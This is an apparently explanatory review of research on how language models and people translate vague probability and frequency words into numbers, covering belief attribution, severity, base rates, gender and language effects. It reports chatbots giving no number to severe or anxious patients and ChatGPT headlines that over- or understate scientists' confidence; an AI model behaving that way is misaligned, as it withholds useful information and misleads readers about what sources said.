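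In its headline for the climate passage, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the primary driver, and it called the study "comprehensive". In its headline for the vaccine passage, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". "Conclude" is stronger than "probable" and "possible" is weaker, so the climate headline exaggerated the scientists' confidence and the vaccine headline understated it. When asked separately, ChatGPT agreed with the climate claim and disagreed with the vaccine claim.

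Many readers would prefer a cautious headline on a false claim about vaccines, and ChatGPT's developers may have trained it to be careful with that subject. One pair of headlines isn't enough to tell whether the caution comes from such training or from a general habit. But both headlines mislead a reader who wants to know what the scientists thought, and Belem and colleagues point out that a model's knowledge can be out of date or wrong. A model could therefore make a new finding sound weaker than the researchers intended if the finding contradicts what it learned in training.

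### Inability or the wrong question?

Belem and colleagues interpret their results as a failure of theory of mind, in which models confuse their own belief with the speaker's. But a model that can tell the two apart could give the same answers if it checked whether the statement is true instead of reporting Sonia's view.

Experiments with simpler questions help separate these explanations. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models acknowledge a stated belief even if it is false. A user might say "I believe that" followed by a false claim, then ask "Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, but the models gave it only 54.4% of the time. When the false belief belonged to a third person, they were right 80.7% of the time. Sonia is also a third person, so models in 2024 could usually recognise a belief like hers, at least when the question was yes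 or no and the belief was stated without a probability word.

A later version of the study, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covered 24 models. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, the most recent models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but still had difficulty with false statements that began with "I believe that".

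Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, investigated why this happens. They tested ten downloadable models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 1,000 true and false claims from the same benchmark, and also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I believe" and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt".

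The reversal for "doubt" is what we would expect if the model were fact-checking the claim. When a user doubts a false claim, the doubt is justified, so a model that checks the claim answers yes, which happens to be correct. When the claim is true, the doubt is mistaken, so the model is more likely to answer no.

The models' written reasoning also supports this. About 43% of the reasoning texts that Nguyen and Salim sampled consisted mainly of fact-checking the claim. When the claim was false, those texts led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. The gap could be due to the questions that prompt checking rather than the checking itself, so they also changed the instructions. Forbidding the models to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Requiring them to check lowered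 it to 37.2%.

An added instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks, so these models must already be able to report a user's belief in many of the cases where they fail to. But even when the prompt told them not to check the claim, accuracy was still only 62.0% on false claims introduced with "vaguely remember".

Nguyen and Salim also measured how much weight each model gave to the words of the claim when it produced its answer. Nine of the ten models gave false claims significantly more weight when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Reducing this weight in Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% and only slightly reduced its ability to judge whether claims were true. The same intervention had little or no clear benefit in the other nine models, so the result doesn't establish a general mechanism.

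It is less clear whether fact-checking also explains the numbers models gave for Sonia's "unlikely". Belem and colleagues asked the models for the probability "from Sonia's perspective" and defined 0 and 100 in terms of her certainty, so the models had less reason to mistake whose belief mattered. But they did not tell the models to ignore whether the statement was true.

The prompt also began with two worked examples in which the speakers were right. One thought it impossible that the Sun orbits the Earth, and the other was certain that all metals conduct electricity. These examples could have led a model to judge the statements themselves. Belem and colleagues tested this on three OpenAI models by swapping true and false examples. On average, the swaps moved the answers by about 3 points at most for ChatGPT and by less than 1.5 for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the examples are unlikely to be the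 main cause.

Fact-checking is the better-supported explanation for the yes-or-no questions. It could also affect how models read probability words, and the ambiguity of "possible" could make the effect larger there. Repeating the trivia experiment with an instruction not to check the statements would test this explanation. If the gap nearly disappeared, the models would have been judging whether the statements were true instead of how sure the speaker was. If the gap remained, the problem would more likely be how the models represent another person's uncertainty.

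No published study appears to have run that test, or to have repeated the original number task on models released since mid-2024. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer models, but only on words without any surrounding statement, so their results can't show whether the effect persists. The closest recent substitute is Nguyen and Salim's experiment, which shows that beliefs and facts still interfere with each other in some models available in 2026. However, it didn't include closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude, and it didn't ask for a number. Repeating the trivia experiment on a closed model would take only 840 questions, one for each combination of statement and phrase.

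## Do readings shift with severity, base rate and subject matter as people's do?

People read a probability word as a higher number when the event is common than when it is rare. A serious outcome can raise or lower the number compared with a mild one, depending on the situation. Some chatbots' readings also change with the circumstances, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether they change in the same direction and by the same amount as people's.

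### Common and rare events

An event's base rate is how common it is in general. Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003) gives the example of a "slight chance" of rain, which people take to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid.

*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986) describes two experiments. In one, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In the other, students interpreted matched forecasts that differed only in how probable a separate group had previously judged the events to be. Readings of neutral words such as "possible" and high ones such as "usually" rose strongly with the base rate, while readings of low words such as "rarely" moved much less.

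The students' readings looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. With a weight *w* for the base rate, that would be

reading = (1 − *w*) × word alone + *w* × base rate

Suppose *w* is 0.3 and a student takes "possible" by itself to mean 40%. The student then reads it as 31% when the event's base rate is 10%, and as 49% when the base rate is 70%. At the same weight, the reading of a word that means 10% by itself would also rise by 18 points, from 10% to 28%. Readings of low words moved much less than those of other words, so readers must give the base rate less weight when the word is low.

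A reader can sensibly use the base rate to interpret a vague word. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that the typical person accepts a range of more than 50 percentage points for "possible", compared with about 10 for "almost certain". A reader can't tell from the word alone where in that range the speaker's estimate lies, and the base rate helps them guess. But a forecaster who calls snow "possible" has normally already considered how often it snows, so a reader who chooses a number outside the word's range because of the base rate is probably counting the same information twice.

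Context also affects how people perceive exact numbers. In an experiment from *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%* (1999), Windschitl and Weber had participants read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta tended to describe this risk with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought it was Honolulu chose phrases such as "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group also later recalled a higher number. Other experiments in the series suggest that such effects can depend on how typical the event seems, independently of how common people think it is.

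### Serious and mild outcomes

The effect of severity is harder to isolate, because serious illnesses tend to be rarer than mild ones. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) tried to separate severity from base rate. According to Patt and Schrag, participants in one of its experiments estimated the probability a doctor meant when using the same words about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. At first they gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions. After learning that the conditions were equally common, they gave higher numbers as severity increased, but the numbers fell again for life-threatening conditions.

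Bonnefon and Villejoubert later measured the size of the effect for the word "possibly" in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006). They asked people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and likewise for deafness. Each condition had an incidence of about 4% in the French population. Participants rated how well each of ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers took the best match as the reading.

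The analysis covered 810 people, after excluding 131 who considered insomnia the worse news. The average reading was 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 9 points for the difference. This difference is small compared with the variation between people, which had a standard deviation of more than 30 points. It is more informative than the two averages themselves, because the scale started at 10%, so someone who rated all ten percentages equally would count as reading "possibly" as 55%.

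Weber and Hilton had suggested that serious events draw people's attention to higher probabilities, which they called a "worry effect". Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed politeness as the explanation instead. A doctor may say "possibly" because he is unsure, or because he is fairly sure and wants to soften the news. Patients who suspect he is softening the news will read the word as a high probability, and they have more reason to suspect this when the news is bad.

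To test this, the researchers also asked participants why the doctor had used the word. The table gives the average reading for each answer, with the number of people in brackets.

| Why the doctor said "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| He wasn't sure | 57% (669) | 55% (324) |
| He was being tactful | 71% (141) | 74% (486) |
| Both answers combined | 59% (810) | 67% (810) |

Among people who interpreted the doctor's intent the same way, severity made little difference to the reading. But the share who thought the doctor was being tactful rose from 17.4% for insomnia to 60% for deafness. Their readings were higher than the others' by 14 points for insomnia and 19 for deafness, an average of 16.5. The change in the share therefore accounts for about 0.426 × 16.5 ≈ 7 points, nearly the whole effect. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions read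 the word as 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

These results fit the politeness explanation better than the worry effect, which should have raised the readings of those 295 people too. But participants chose their own answer about the doctor's motive after giving their ratings. Some may have had another reason to think deafness was probable, then concluded that a doctor who said only "possibly" must have been tactful. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* cites later studies consistent with the politeness explanation, in which hearers who assumed that a speaker was polite or cautious adjusted the numbers for bad outcomes upwards.

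Severity can also lower a reading. Patt and Schrag gave students at Boston University a television forecast that called an event "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The most common interpretation was a probability of 1–10% when the event was a hurricane hitting land near Boston, and 10–33% when it was early snow flurries. Another group played the forecaster and described a 10% chance in words, tending to choose stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow.

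Patt and Schrag conclude that forecasters exaggerate the probability of serious events and that viewers correct for it. Base rates could also explain the viewers' readings, since viewers may have thought a hurricane near Boston rarer than a cold day in September. If viewers do correct for exaggeration, they adjust in the opposite direction from patients, who expect a tactful doctor to play down bad news.

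### What a model would have to do

A model that gives "possibly" the same number for deafness and insomnia is consistent, but it doesn't read the word as the French participants did. To compare it with them, we can subtract their shift from the model's:

(*m*₁ − *m*₂) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the model's readings for deafness and insomnia, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are people's. People's shift is 67 − 59 = 8 points. A model that answers 59 both times scores −8, although it matches people exactly on insomnia. A model that answers 80 and 72 scores 0, although both answers are 13 points higher than people's. Comparing overall averages can't reveal this difference between the models.

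Whether a model should shift its readings as people do depends on its task. It should when predicting what a patient will understand by "possibly", but when working out what a doctor meant, it should do so only if the doctor was being tactful.

### Four chatbots and ten medical words

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested whether a condition's severity affects chatbots' answers. In March 2025 they sent simulated patient questions about ten words to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

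In the first experiment the chatbots could answer freely, and most of the time they gave no number. The table shows the percentage of answers without a number. Jackson and colleagues report the rates for all, severe and anxious prompts. The mild and calm rates can be calculated from these, because the confidence intervals imply that half of each model's 800 prompts were severe and half were anxious.

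| Model | All prompts | Mild | Severe | Calm | Anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5 | 88.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 91.8 | 94.2 |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1 | 65.7 | 86.5 | 61.2 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9 | 23.3 | 38.5 | 19.0 | 42.8 |

Across all four models, the odds of getting no number were 3.25 times as high for severe conditions as for mild ones, and anxious wording multiplied the odds by 4.63. Grok was typical, with its odds of giving no number rising from about 1.9 to 1 for mild conditions to about 6.4 to 1 for severe ones. Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

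The patients with the most at stake were the least likely to get a number, though earlier research had found that patients want one. Doctors may be more likely to give numbers in such cases. Maloney and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Juanchich and Sirota in which people giving medical information preferred numbers when the possible consequences were very serious.

In the second experiment, the chatbots were instructed to give a single probability. The next table compares their average answers for mild conditions and calm patients with average human readings from an earlier meta-analysis and with the European Commission's guidelines for describing side effects. All figures are percentages.

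| Word | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 10.0 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 0.01–0.1 |
| uncommon | 17.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 0.1–1 |
| unlikely | 17.7 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 | – |
| possible | 43.3 | 24.7 | 55.5 | 13.8 | 26.2 | – |
| common | 58.7 | 38.5 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 16.5 | 1–10 |
| very common | 60.1 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 10 or more |
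| probable | 69.9 | 69.8 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 70.2 | – |
| likely | 71.9 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 66.8 | 67.8 | – |
| usual | 75.4 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 15.1 | – |
| very likely | 84.3 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 79.0 | – |

For "unlikely", "probable", "likely" and "very likely", the four models' average is within 3 points of the human figure. "Possible" is again the exception among the probability words. The four models average 30%, 13 points below people, whereas the 19 models in the study by Petridis and colleagues averaged 14 points above people. The medical subject could explain the reversal, if the models' readings reflect the fact that most side effects are uncommon. But the two studies also used different models, prompts and human data, and the four models gave widely different figures for the word.

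Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' numbers could reinforce patients' misunderstandings because they are closer to lay readings than to the guidelines, but some words don't fit that pattern. For "common", Grok's and Claude's numbers are closer to the guidelines' upper limit of 10% than to people's 58.7%. For "rare", every model's number except Gemini's is closer to the guidelines in percentage points. However, Claude's 4.2% for "rare" is 42 times the guidelines' upper limit, so a patient who relied on it would still greatly overestimate the risk.

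Severity or anxious wording made a statistically significant difference to the reading in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. Chance alone would produce about two such results. But the article gives neither the direction nor the size of the changes, and even small changes would have been significant. Each average for mild conditions and calm patients comes from 20 answers, with a typical standard deviation of about 4 points. If the test compared the four combinations of severity and tone, and only one of them differed, a shift of about 3 points would be significant. In seven of the 40 cases the standard deviation was zero, so any consistent change would be significant.

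No people answered the same mild and severe questions, so the study shows that these chatbots' readings depend on context, but not whether they shift as people's do. Some changes may also not reflect a different interpretation of the word. A chatbot answering an anxious patient might choose a lower number to reassure her, not because it is allowing for the doctor's tact.

### Headaches and investments

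Maloney's coordination game did put the same questions to people and GPT-4 in two contexts, headaches and investments, with 25 people in each. Straight lines fitted to the readings in the two contexts had these values:

| | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.15 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4 | −2.41 | 0.977 |

According to the fitted lines, a phrase read as 70% in one context would be read as about 63% in the other by people and 66% by GPT-4. None of the intercepts or slopes differed significantly from the values for no shift (an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1), and Maloney and colleagues conclude that context had little effect on either people or GPT-4.

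This is a weak test of whether GPT-4 shifts when people do, since people hardly shifted. It also can't rule out effects as large as the one for deafness. If readings of a phrase have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 25 has a standard error of 20 × √(2/25) ≈ 5.7 points, so the test could easily miss an 8-point shift in one phrase. The fitted lines use all 23 phrases and so detect a general shift better, but the human slope could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.04.

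The design also removed the main reason for a severity effect. Both contexts involved fairly ordinary events, and the players imagined using the phrases themselves, so someone playing the doctor did not have to guess whether the doctor was being tactful.

GPT-4's two outliers were much larger shifts than any general effect of context. It put "low risk" at 10% for headaches but 85% for investments. The 10% is close to ordinary usage, since Teigen reports that students and doctors take "low risk" to mean about 5–10%. The median person didn't interpret the phrase as GPT-4 did for investments, so here the model was more sensitive to context than people were. Its 95% for "not certain" as a doctor never recurred and looks more like an accident. That figure is well outside the 5–70% range that Teigen cites from an earlier study of the phrase.

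People's ratings of how ambiguous the phrases were did change with the context. When ratings in one context were plotted against ratings in the other, the line for people had a slope of 0.819, significantly below 1, and the line for GPT-4 had an intercept of 8.42, significantly above 0. If both graphs have the same axes, a phrase rated 50 in one context would be rated 41 in the other by people and 55 by GPT-4, which would mean their ratings shifted in opposite directions. According to the captions, however, both people and GPT-4 rated the phrases as more ambiguous in the medical context.

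Models and people differ more clearly when they choose the words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's phrase for a given probability didn't depend on the subject. Patt and Schrag's students, who had a similar list of seven phrases, chose stronger words for a 10% chance of a hurricane than for a 10% chance of snow. The list may have prompted GPT-5.4 to follow an official scale, which requires the same phrase for the same probability whatever the subject. But viewers who expect a forecaster to exaggerate could take GPT-5.4's warnings too lightly.

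### Base rates and language models

No experiment published by October 2026 seems to have varied an event's base rate and measured how a model's reading of the same word changed. The closest evidence is the experiment with true and false trivia, in which models' own beliefs moved their readings of positive phrases more than those of negative ones. Similarly, base rates move people's readings of words for high values more than those of words for low values. A tendency to combine the word with prior expectations could explain both results. But knowing whether a trivia statement is true is different from knowing how often an event happens, and people showed much less of the trivia effect than models did.

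Some benchmarks would also count a human-like shift as an error. The pooled human benchmark of Duan and colleagues, for example, has only one number per phrase. If a model read "possible" as 8 points higher for deafness than for insomnia, as the French participants did, its reading would differ from that number in at least one of the two cases.

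## Do the identity of the speaker and the language of the prompt change the reading?

Tang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and found that changing "he" to "she" in a sentence hardly affected how the models read its probability word, while switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved some readings by 10 points or more. The largest of these language effects is probably a translation problem. There seems to be no published test of whether a model reads "likely" differently when the speaker is a doctor, an official or a neighbour.

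### He, she and neither

Tang and colleagues wrote ten short sentences about a person's routine, such as "She … takes the bus to work" and "She … remembers to bring an umbrella when it's cloudy". They filled the blanks with their usual 17 phrases and repeated the set with "he". At temperature zero, this gave ten answers per phrase for each pronoun. The pronoun gives the gender of the person described, but the speaker is anonymous, so the experiment can't show whether the speaker's gender matters.

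Within each model, the answers for "he" and "she" were very similar. Tang and colleagues name only one exception, GPT-4's reading of "probably", but the two medians were equal and the *p*-value of 0.07 is above the usual 5% threshold. With 17 phrases and two GPT models, chance would produce about two *p*-values that low.

The rank test was not very sensitive, though. It compares each of the ten answers for one pronoun with each of the ten for the other, and the difference is significant only if one pronoun gets the higher number in about 76 of the 100 pairs, counting ties as half. Because both sets used the same sentences, comparing the answers sentence by sentence would have been better. If "she" raised every answer by 2 points but the answers varied by 20 points from sentence to sentence, the rank test would probably miss the shift. It would have detected such a shift for the several phrases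 where a model gave nearly the same number for every sentence. For "highly unlikely", "improbable" and "highly likely", some sets of ten answers were all the same number, a much narrower range than people's.

The answers also differed from those for the neutral sentences, mostly in GPT-3.5 and on low-probability phrases. GPT-3.5's median for sentences with "he" differed from its neutral median by 4 points for "almost no chance" and 5 points for "little chance", and the rank statistics imply that the readings with "he" were higher. But the pronoun may not be the cause, because the neutral sentences are about other topics, such as a film festival, a military airfield and tomorrow's weather.

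Tang and colleagues summarize these results inconsistently. In their introduction, they report that all the models diverged more from people on gendered sentences than on neutral ones. In their results section, they describe the differences as similar for both kinds of sentence, and in their discussion they call the divergence minimal for most phrases. The introduction's claim is therefore the least well supported of the three.

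### Two press accounts of the pronoun result

Writing for the public in February 2026, Kejriwal reported that the estimates "often became more rigid" when a prompt changed from "he" to "she", and he attributed this to biases in the training data. Two months later, Ballon described the result differently in the institute's article, saying that the answers became less varied when the prompt specified a gender, whether male or female.

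The preprint's data fit Ballon's account better. Tang and colleagues describe the narrowing for both pronouns and report no test of whether it was stronger for "she". The rank test can't determine this, because it mainly detects whether one set of answers is higher than another and can miss a difference in spread. The preprint doesn't support a contrast between "he" and "she", though the journal version may contain additional analyses.

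Ballon also goes too far when he writes that the same sentence can sound more confident simply because a pronoun changed. In the preprint, the sentences with "he" and "she" never appear in a neutral form. All ten describe everyday habits, and at temperature zero a model's answers vary only because the sentences do. Ten similar sentences should therefore produce more uniform answers than 15 sentences on unrelated subjects, whatever the pronoun.

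According to Ballon, the researchers' other explanation is that sentences about "he" or "she" are more formulaic in the training data and push models towards fixed answers. Using "they" in the same ten sentences would distinguish between the two explanations. If the answers varied as little as before, the pronoun would not be responsible.

### The same sentences in Chinese

For the language comparison, Tang and colleagues translated their 15 neutral sentences into Chinese by hand and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4.0. The instructions differed slightly between the two languages. In English, the researchers asked for a short answer between 0 and 1, while in Chinese they required two decimal places and no intermediate reasoning. They tested ERNIE-4.0 only in Chinese.

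The table shows how far the median reading moved from English to Chinese on the three phrases that Tang and colleagues single out.

| Phrase | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| highly likely | −10 | −10 |
| very good chance | −15 | −10 |
| we doubt | +65 | +40 |

Tang and colleagues give only the sizes of these gaps, but their other figures let us work out the directions. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" was 30 in English, so with a gap of 40 the Chinese median must have been 70. The rank statistic for that comparison is 14 out of 225 pairs. GPT-3.5's is 15.5, so its reading must have risen too. For the other two phrases, the statistic is between 163.5 and 195, on the other side of the halfway point of 112.5, so those readings must have fallen. GPT-4's median for "highly likely" therefore fell from 90 in English to 80 in Chinese.

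The summaries conflict here too. Tang and colleagues write in one place that the two languages made only minor differences and in another that the shift to Chinese produced a "more significant divergence". Both descriptions are defensible, since the three phrases in the table show large gaps and are not typical of all 17.

Training mostly on Chinese text does not explain the differences between ERNIE-4.0 and the GPT models well. In Chinese, GPT-3.5's median for "almost certain" was 11.5 points from ERNIE-4.0's, and GPT-4's was 7.5 points from it. The rank statistics fall on opposite sides of the halfway point, so one GPT model was below ERNIE-4.0 and the other above it. The two GPT models were therefore 19 points apart, further from each other than either was from ERNIE-4.0. "Almost no chance" showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

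### "Doubt" or "suspect"?

In Chinese, GPT-4 put "we doubt" at 70%, ERNIE-4.0 put it at 60%, and GPT-3.5 must have put it at 65% or higher. All three therefore took a phrase that expresses disbelief in English to mean that the event would probably happen.

The most likely reason is translation. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", and often does when a statement follows it. A Chinese prompt with this verb could therefore mean "we suspect that they will launch before us", which would make 60% or 70% a sensible reading. This would also explain why models from two companies made the same jump on this phrase and on no other.

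It is unconfirmed that the verb caused the gaps of 40 and 65 points, because Tang and colleagues print the Chinese sentences but not the list of phrases that went into the blanks. Their one worked example is also unclear, since they give the word as *kěnéng*, which covers both "possible" and "likely", but the finished prompt contains *hěn kěnéng*, which adds "very". Repeating the test with a Chinese phrase for "we don't think" would show whether the verb was the cause. Until then, the gaps shouldn't count as evidence that models understand uncertainty differently in Chinese.

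Professional translators have made a similar mistake with a much larger audience. In the Chinese version of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, the term for "unlikely" literally meant "impossible". In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) showed that term to Chinese students, and 51% of them gave it a probability of zero.

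### Whose readings should a Chinese answer match?

Harris and colleagues replaced the faulty term with a better translation and compared Chinese and British readings of seven of the panel's phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Participants gave the number that best fitted each phrase when an expert used it to describe a future event. The participants in the first study were 110 first-year psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, a city in eastern China. In the second, the researchers approached 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan.

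| | China | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Students: average distance from 50% | 19.6 points | 32.0 points |
| Students: average width of the middle half of answers | 25.9 points | 13.5 points |
| Students: all seven phrases in the panel's order | 6% | 37% |
| Park visitors: average distance from 50% | 18.8 points | 24.1 points |
| Park visitors: all seven phrases in the panel's order | 9% | 20% |

The Chinese participants' readings were closer to the middle of the scale, and the students' readings also varied more from person to person. In both studies, the median Chinese reading was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely", although the panel defines "likely" as at least 66%. This may be partly because "possible" and "likely" overlap in everyday Chinese.

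Giving two neighbouring phrases the same number was enough to fail the ordering test, so the low percentages don't mean that the participants confused "likely" with "unlikely". Still, a model that gave the seven Chinese phrases seven different numbers in the right order would do something that 94% of the Chinese students did not.

The contrast between the countries is less clear for the lowest phrases. The Hyde Park visitors put "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" closer to 50% than the visitors in Jinan did, and their answers for low phrases varied more. Harris and colleagues overheard one British participant planning to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive. The park samples also differed in age, sex and education. When they adjusted for these factors, the difference in average distance from 50% was no longer significant in the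 park study alone (*p* = 0.085), but it was clearly significant when they combined both studies.

These results matter for language models because Tang and colleagues judged ERNIE-4.0's Chinese answers against the University of Illinois survey, whose participants answered in English. If *m* is a model's reading in Chinese, *h*₁ is the reading of Chinese speakers and *h*₂ is the reading of English speakers, the measured gap is

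*m* − *h*₂ = (*m* − *h*₁) + (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

The first bracket is the model's error for a Chinese user, and the second is a difference between two groups of people. GPT-4's Chinese reading of "highly likely" shows how much the second can matter. It was 80, which is 10 points below the 90 in the University of Illinois survey. If Chinese readers treat the phrase like the panel's "very likely", at 70, then the same answer is 10 points too high:

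80 − 90 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 90)

This example is only illustrative, because the two studies may have used different Chinese words. But it shows that an English benchmark can misstate even the direction of a model's error. The significant differences between ERNIE-4.0 and people on 12 of the 17 phrases could therefore be errors or correct readings for Chinese users.

The models' readings of "highly likely" and "very good chance" were 10 to 15 points closer to the middle of the scale in Chinese than in English. Chinese students' readings were also about 12 points closer to the middle than British students', so the models may have picked up a real difference between the languages, as Kejriwal suggests. But two phrases chosen for their large gaps are too few to establish this, and GPT-4's reading of "almost certain" doesn't seem to have moved the same way. That reading was 7.5 points from ERNIE-4.0's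 and 19 from GPT-3.5's, so it was probably near the top of the scale in Chinese as well.

### Other languages

China and Britain may not be typical of how languages differ. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how 25 groups of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, understood the IPCC's probability words. People generally took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and this pattern was very stable across languages. According to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, FERN's news report on the study, only 27% of the roughly 10,000 participants interpreted the words as the IPCC does, but this rose to 40% when numbers accompanied the words.

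The two human studies are compatible, because a pull towards 50% can exist in every language and still be stronger in some than in others. Harris and colleagues found such a difference, though the British readings also showed the pull. Budescu and colleagues report that readings in different languages became more alike once the numerical ranges appeared beside the words, so the words alone must have left some differences between languages. An English benchmark of a model may therefore give roughly the right pattern of readings for another language, but not the right numbers.

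When a study tests different people in each language, it is hard to tell whether the language or the people caused a difference. Testing bilingual people in both of their languages avoids this problem. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Each person saw 30 questions in each of their two languages.

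The same people relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English at every level of confidence it expressed, including when it hedged. In German they relied somewhat less on the most confident answers, and in French they treated expressions of confidence much as they did in English. Japanese speakers routinely use hedges like "I think" and "maybe", so they may learn little from a hedge about whether the answer is doubtful.

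Rathi and colleagues measured whether people relied on an answer, not what percentage they assigned to a phrase. They took the phrases from models' answers in each language instead of translating them, and matched them by how certain they sounded to raters who reported advanced proficiency in that language. The result is still a reason not to translate an English benchmark, because a hedge in one language can affect a reader differently from a hedge of similar rated strength in another.

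Models adapt their own wording to the language of the prompt. Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models multiple-choice exam questions in five languages and instructed them to express their confidence. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak. Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, which broadly matches how linguists describe speakers of these languages. Every prompt contained five confident and five uncertain examples, so the balance of examples can't explain the differences between languages. Some of the differences could come from the people who rated the expressions, since each language had different raters and they agreed only moderately, least of all in Mandarin.

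GPT-4o used stronger wording in Mandarin than in English, but 18% of its strongly worded answers were wrong in Mandarin, compared with 11% in English. If a Chinese user and an English user gave a strong expression the same number, the Chinese user would therefore overestimate GPT-4o's reliability by more. However, this result concerns how a model uses words. Neither Rathi and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues asked models and native speakers of another language to put numbers on the same phrases.

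The dialect of the prompt could also change the reading. Rathi and colleagues note that expressions of certainty vary between dialects as well as languages, but their experiments compare only languages.

### Who is speaking

People's readings depend partly on what they think the speaker is trying to do. The French patients who thought their doctor was being tactful, for example, took "possibly" to mean a higher probability than those who thought the doctor was unsure. Michael Smithson, who worked on the 24-country study, suggests a related explanation for why the pull towards 50% was stronger for negatively worded phrases. In the Australian National University article *Does language impact climate scepticism?*, he points out that people often use negative wording to soften a threatening statement, such as calling someone "not very kind" instead of "cruel". A reader of "unlikely" may therefore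 wonder whether the speaker is being literal or polite.

Smithson offers this as his own interpretation, and the 24-country result would look the same if negative words were just harder to turn into numbers. The evidence on expertise is even weaker. Harris and colleagues told all their participants to imagine an expert, so we can't tell from their data whether people would read a layperson's "likely" differently. The University of Illinois survey presented phrases without naming a speaker. If people give experts' words different numbers, part of the gap between the two studies' results comes from the imagined speaker.

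The closest evidence for models comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who asked yes-or-no questions and found that models acknowledged a third person's false belief more reliably than the user's. So who holds a belief can affect a model's answer, at least when no probability word is involved. In experiments that ask for numbers, including those of Petridis and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, researchers have mostly left out the speaker.

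Belem and colleagues named a speaker in every prompt, using gendered names such as Sonia. Sorting their models' answers by name would test the effect of the speaker's gender more directly than the sentences with "he" and "she" do. But a name gives no information about the speaker's expertise or tact, which should matter most if people's readings depend on why the speaker chose the word.

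## How do models read frequency words such as "often" and "rarely"?

Frequency words describe how often something happens without giving a count. Researchers have studied how people interpret them for decades but have hardly tested language models on them. The closest thing to a test covers five such words in medical questions. In it, four chatbots' interpretations differed more from people's for these words than for probability words.

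### A share or a count

"Often" can mean a share of occasions, as in "the bus is often late", or a count per period, as in "she often has headaches". The number of occasions links the two:

count per period = share of occasions × occasions per period

If a commuter takes ten buses a week and 70% of them are late, seven are late each week. Headaches have no set number of occasions when they could occur, so to judge whether they happen often, a reader has to compare the count with what is usual. Someone who has three headaches a week has them often, but few people would say that three cups of tea a week is often.

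Peasgood, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *The role of response domain and scale label in the quantitative interpretation*, asked 1,377 UK adults to translate frequency words into a number of times in seven days and a position on a slider from 0 (none of the time) to 100 (all of the time). Each person answered about feeling lonely, feeling happy or being able to do what they wanted. The median count was 5 for "often" in nearly every group, and 3 or 4 for "sometimes". On the slider, the study's regression implies average positions for "often" of about 67 for loneliness and 73 for the other two topics.

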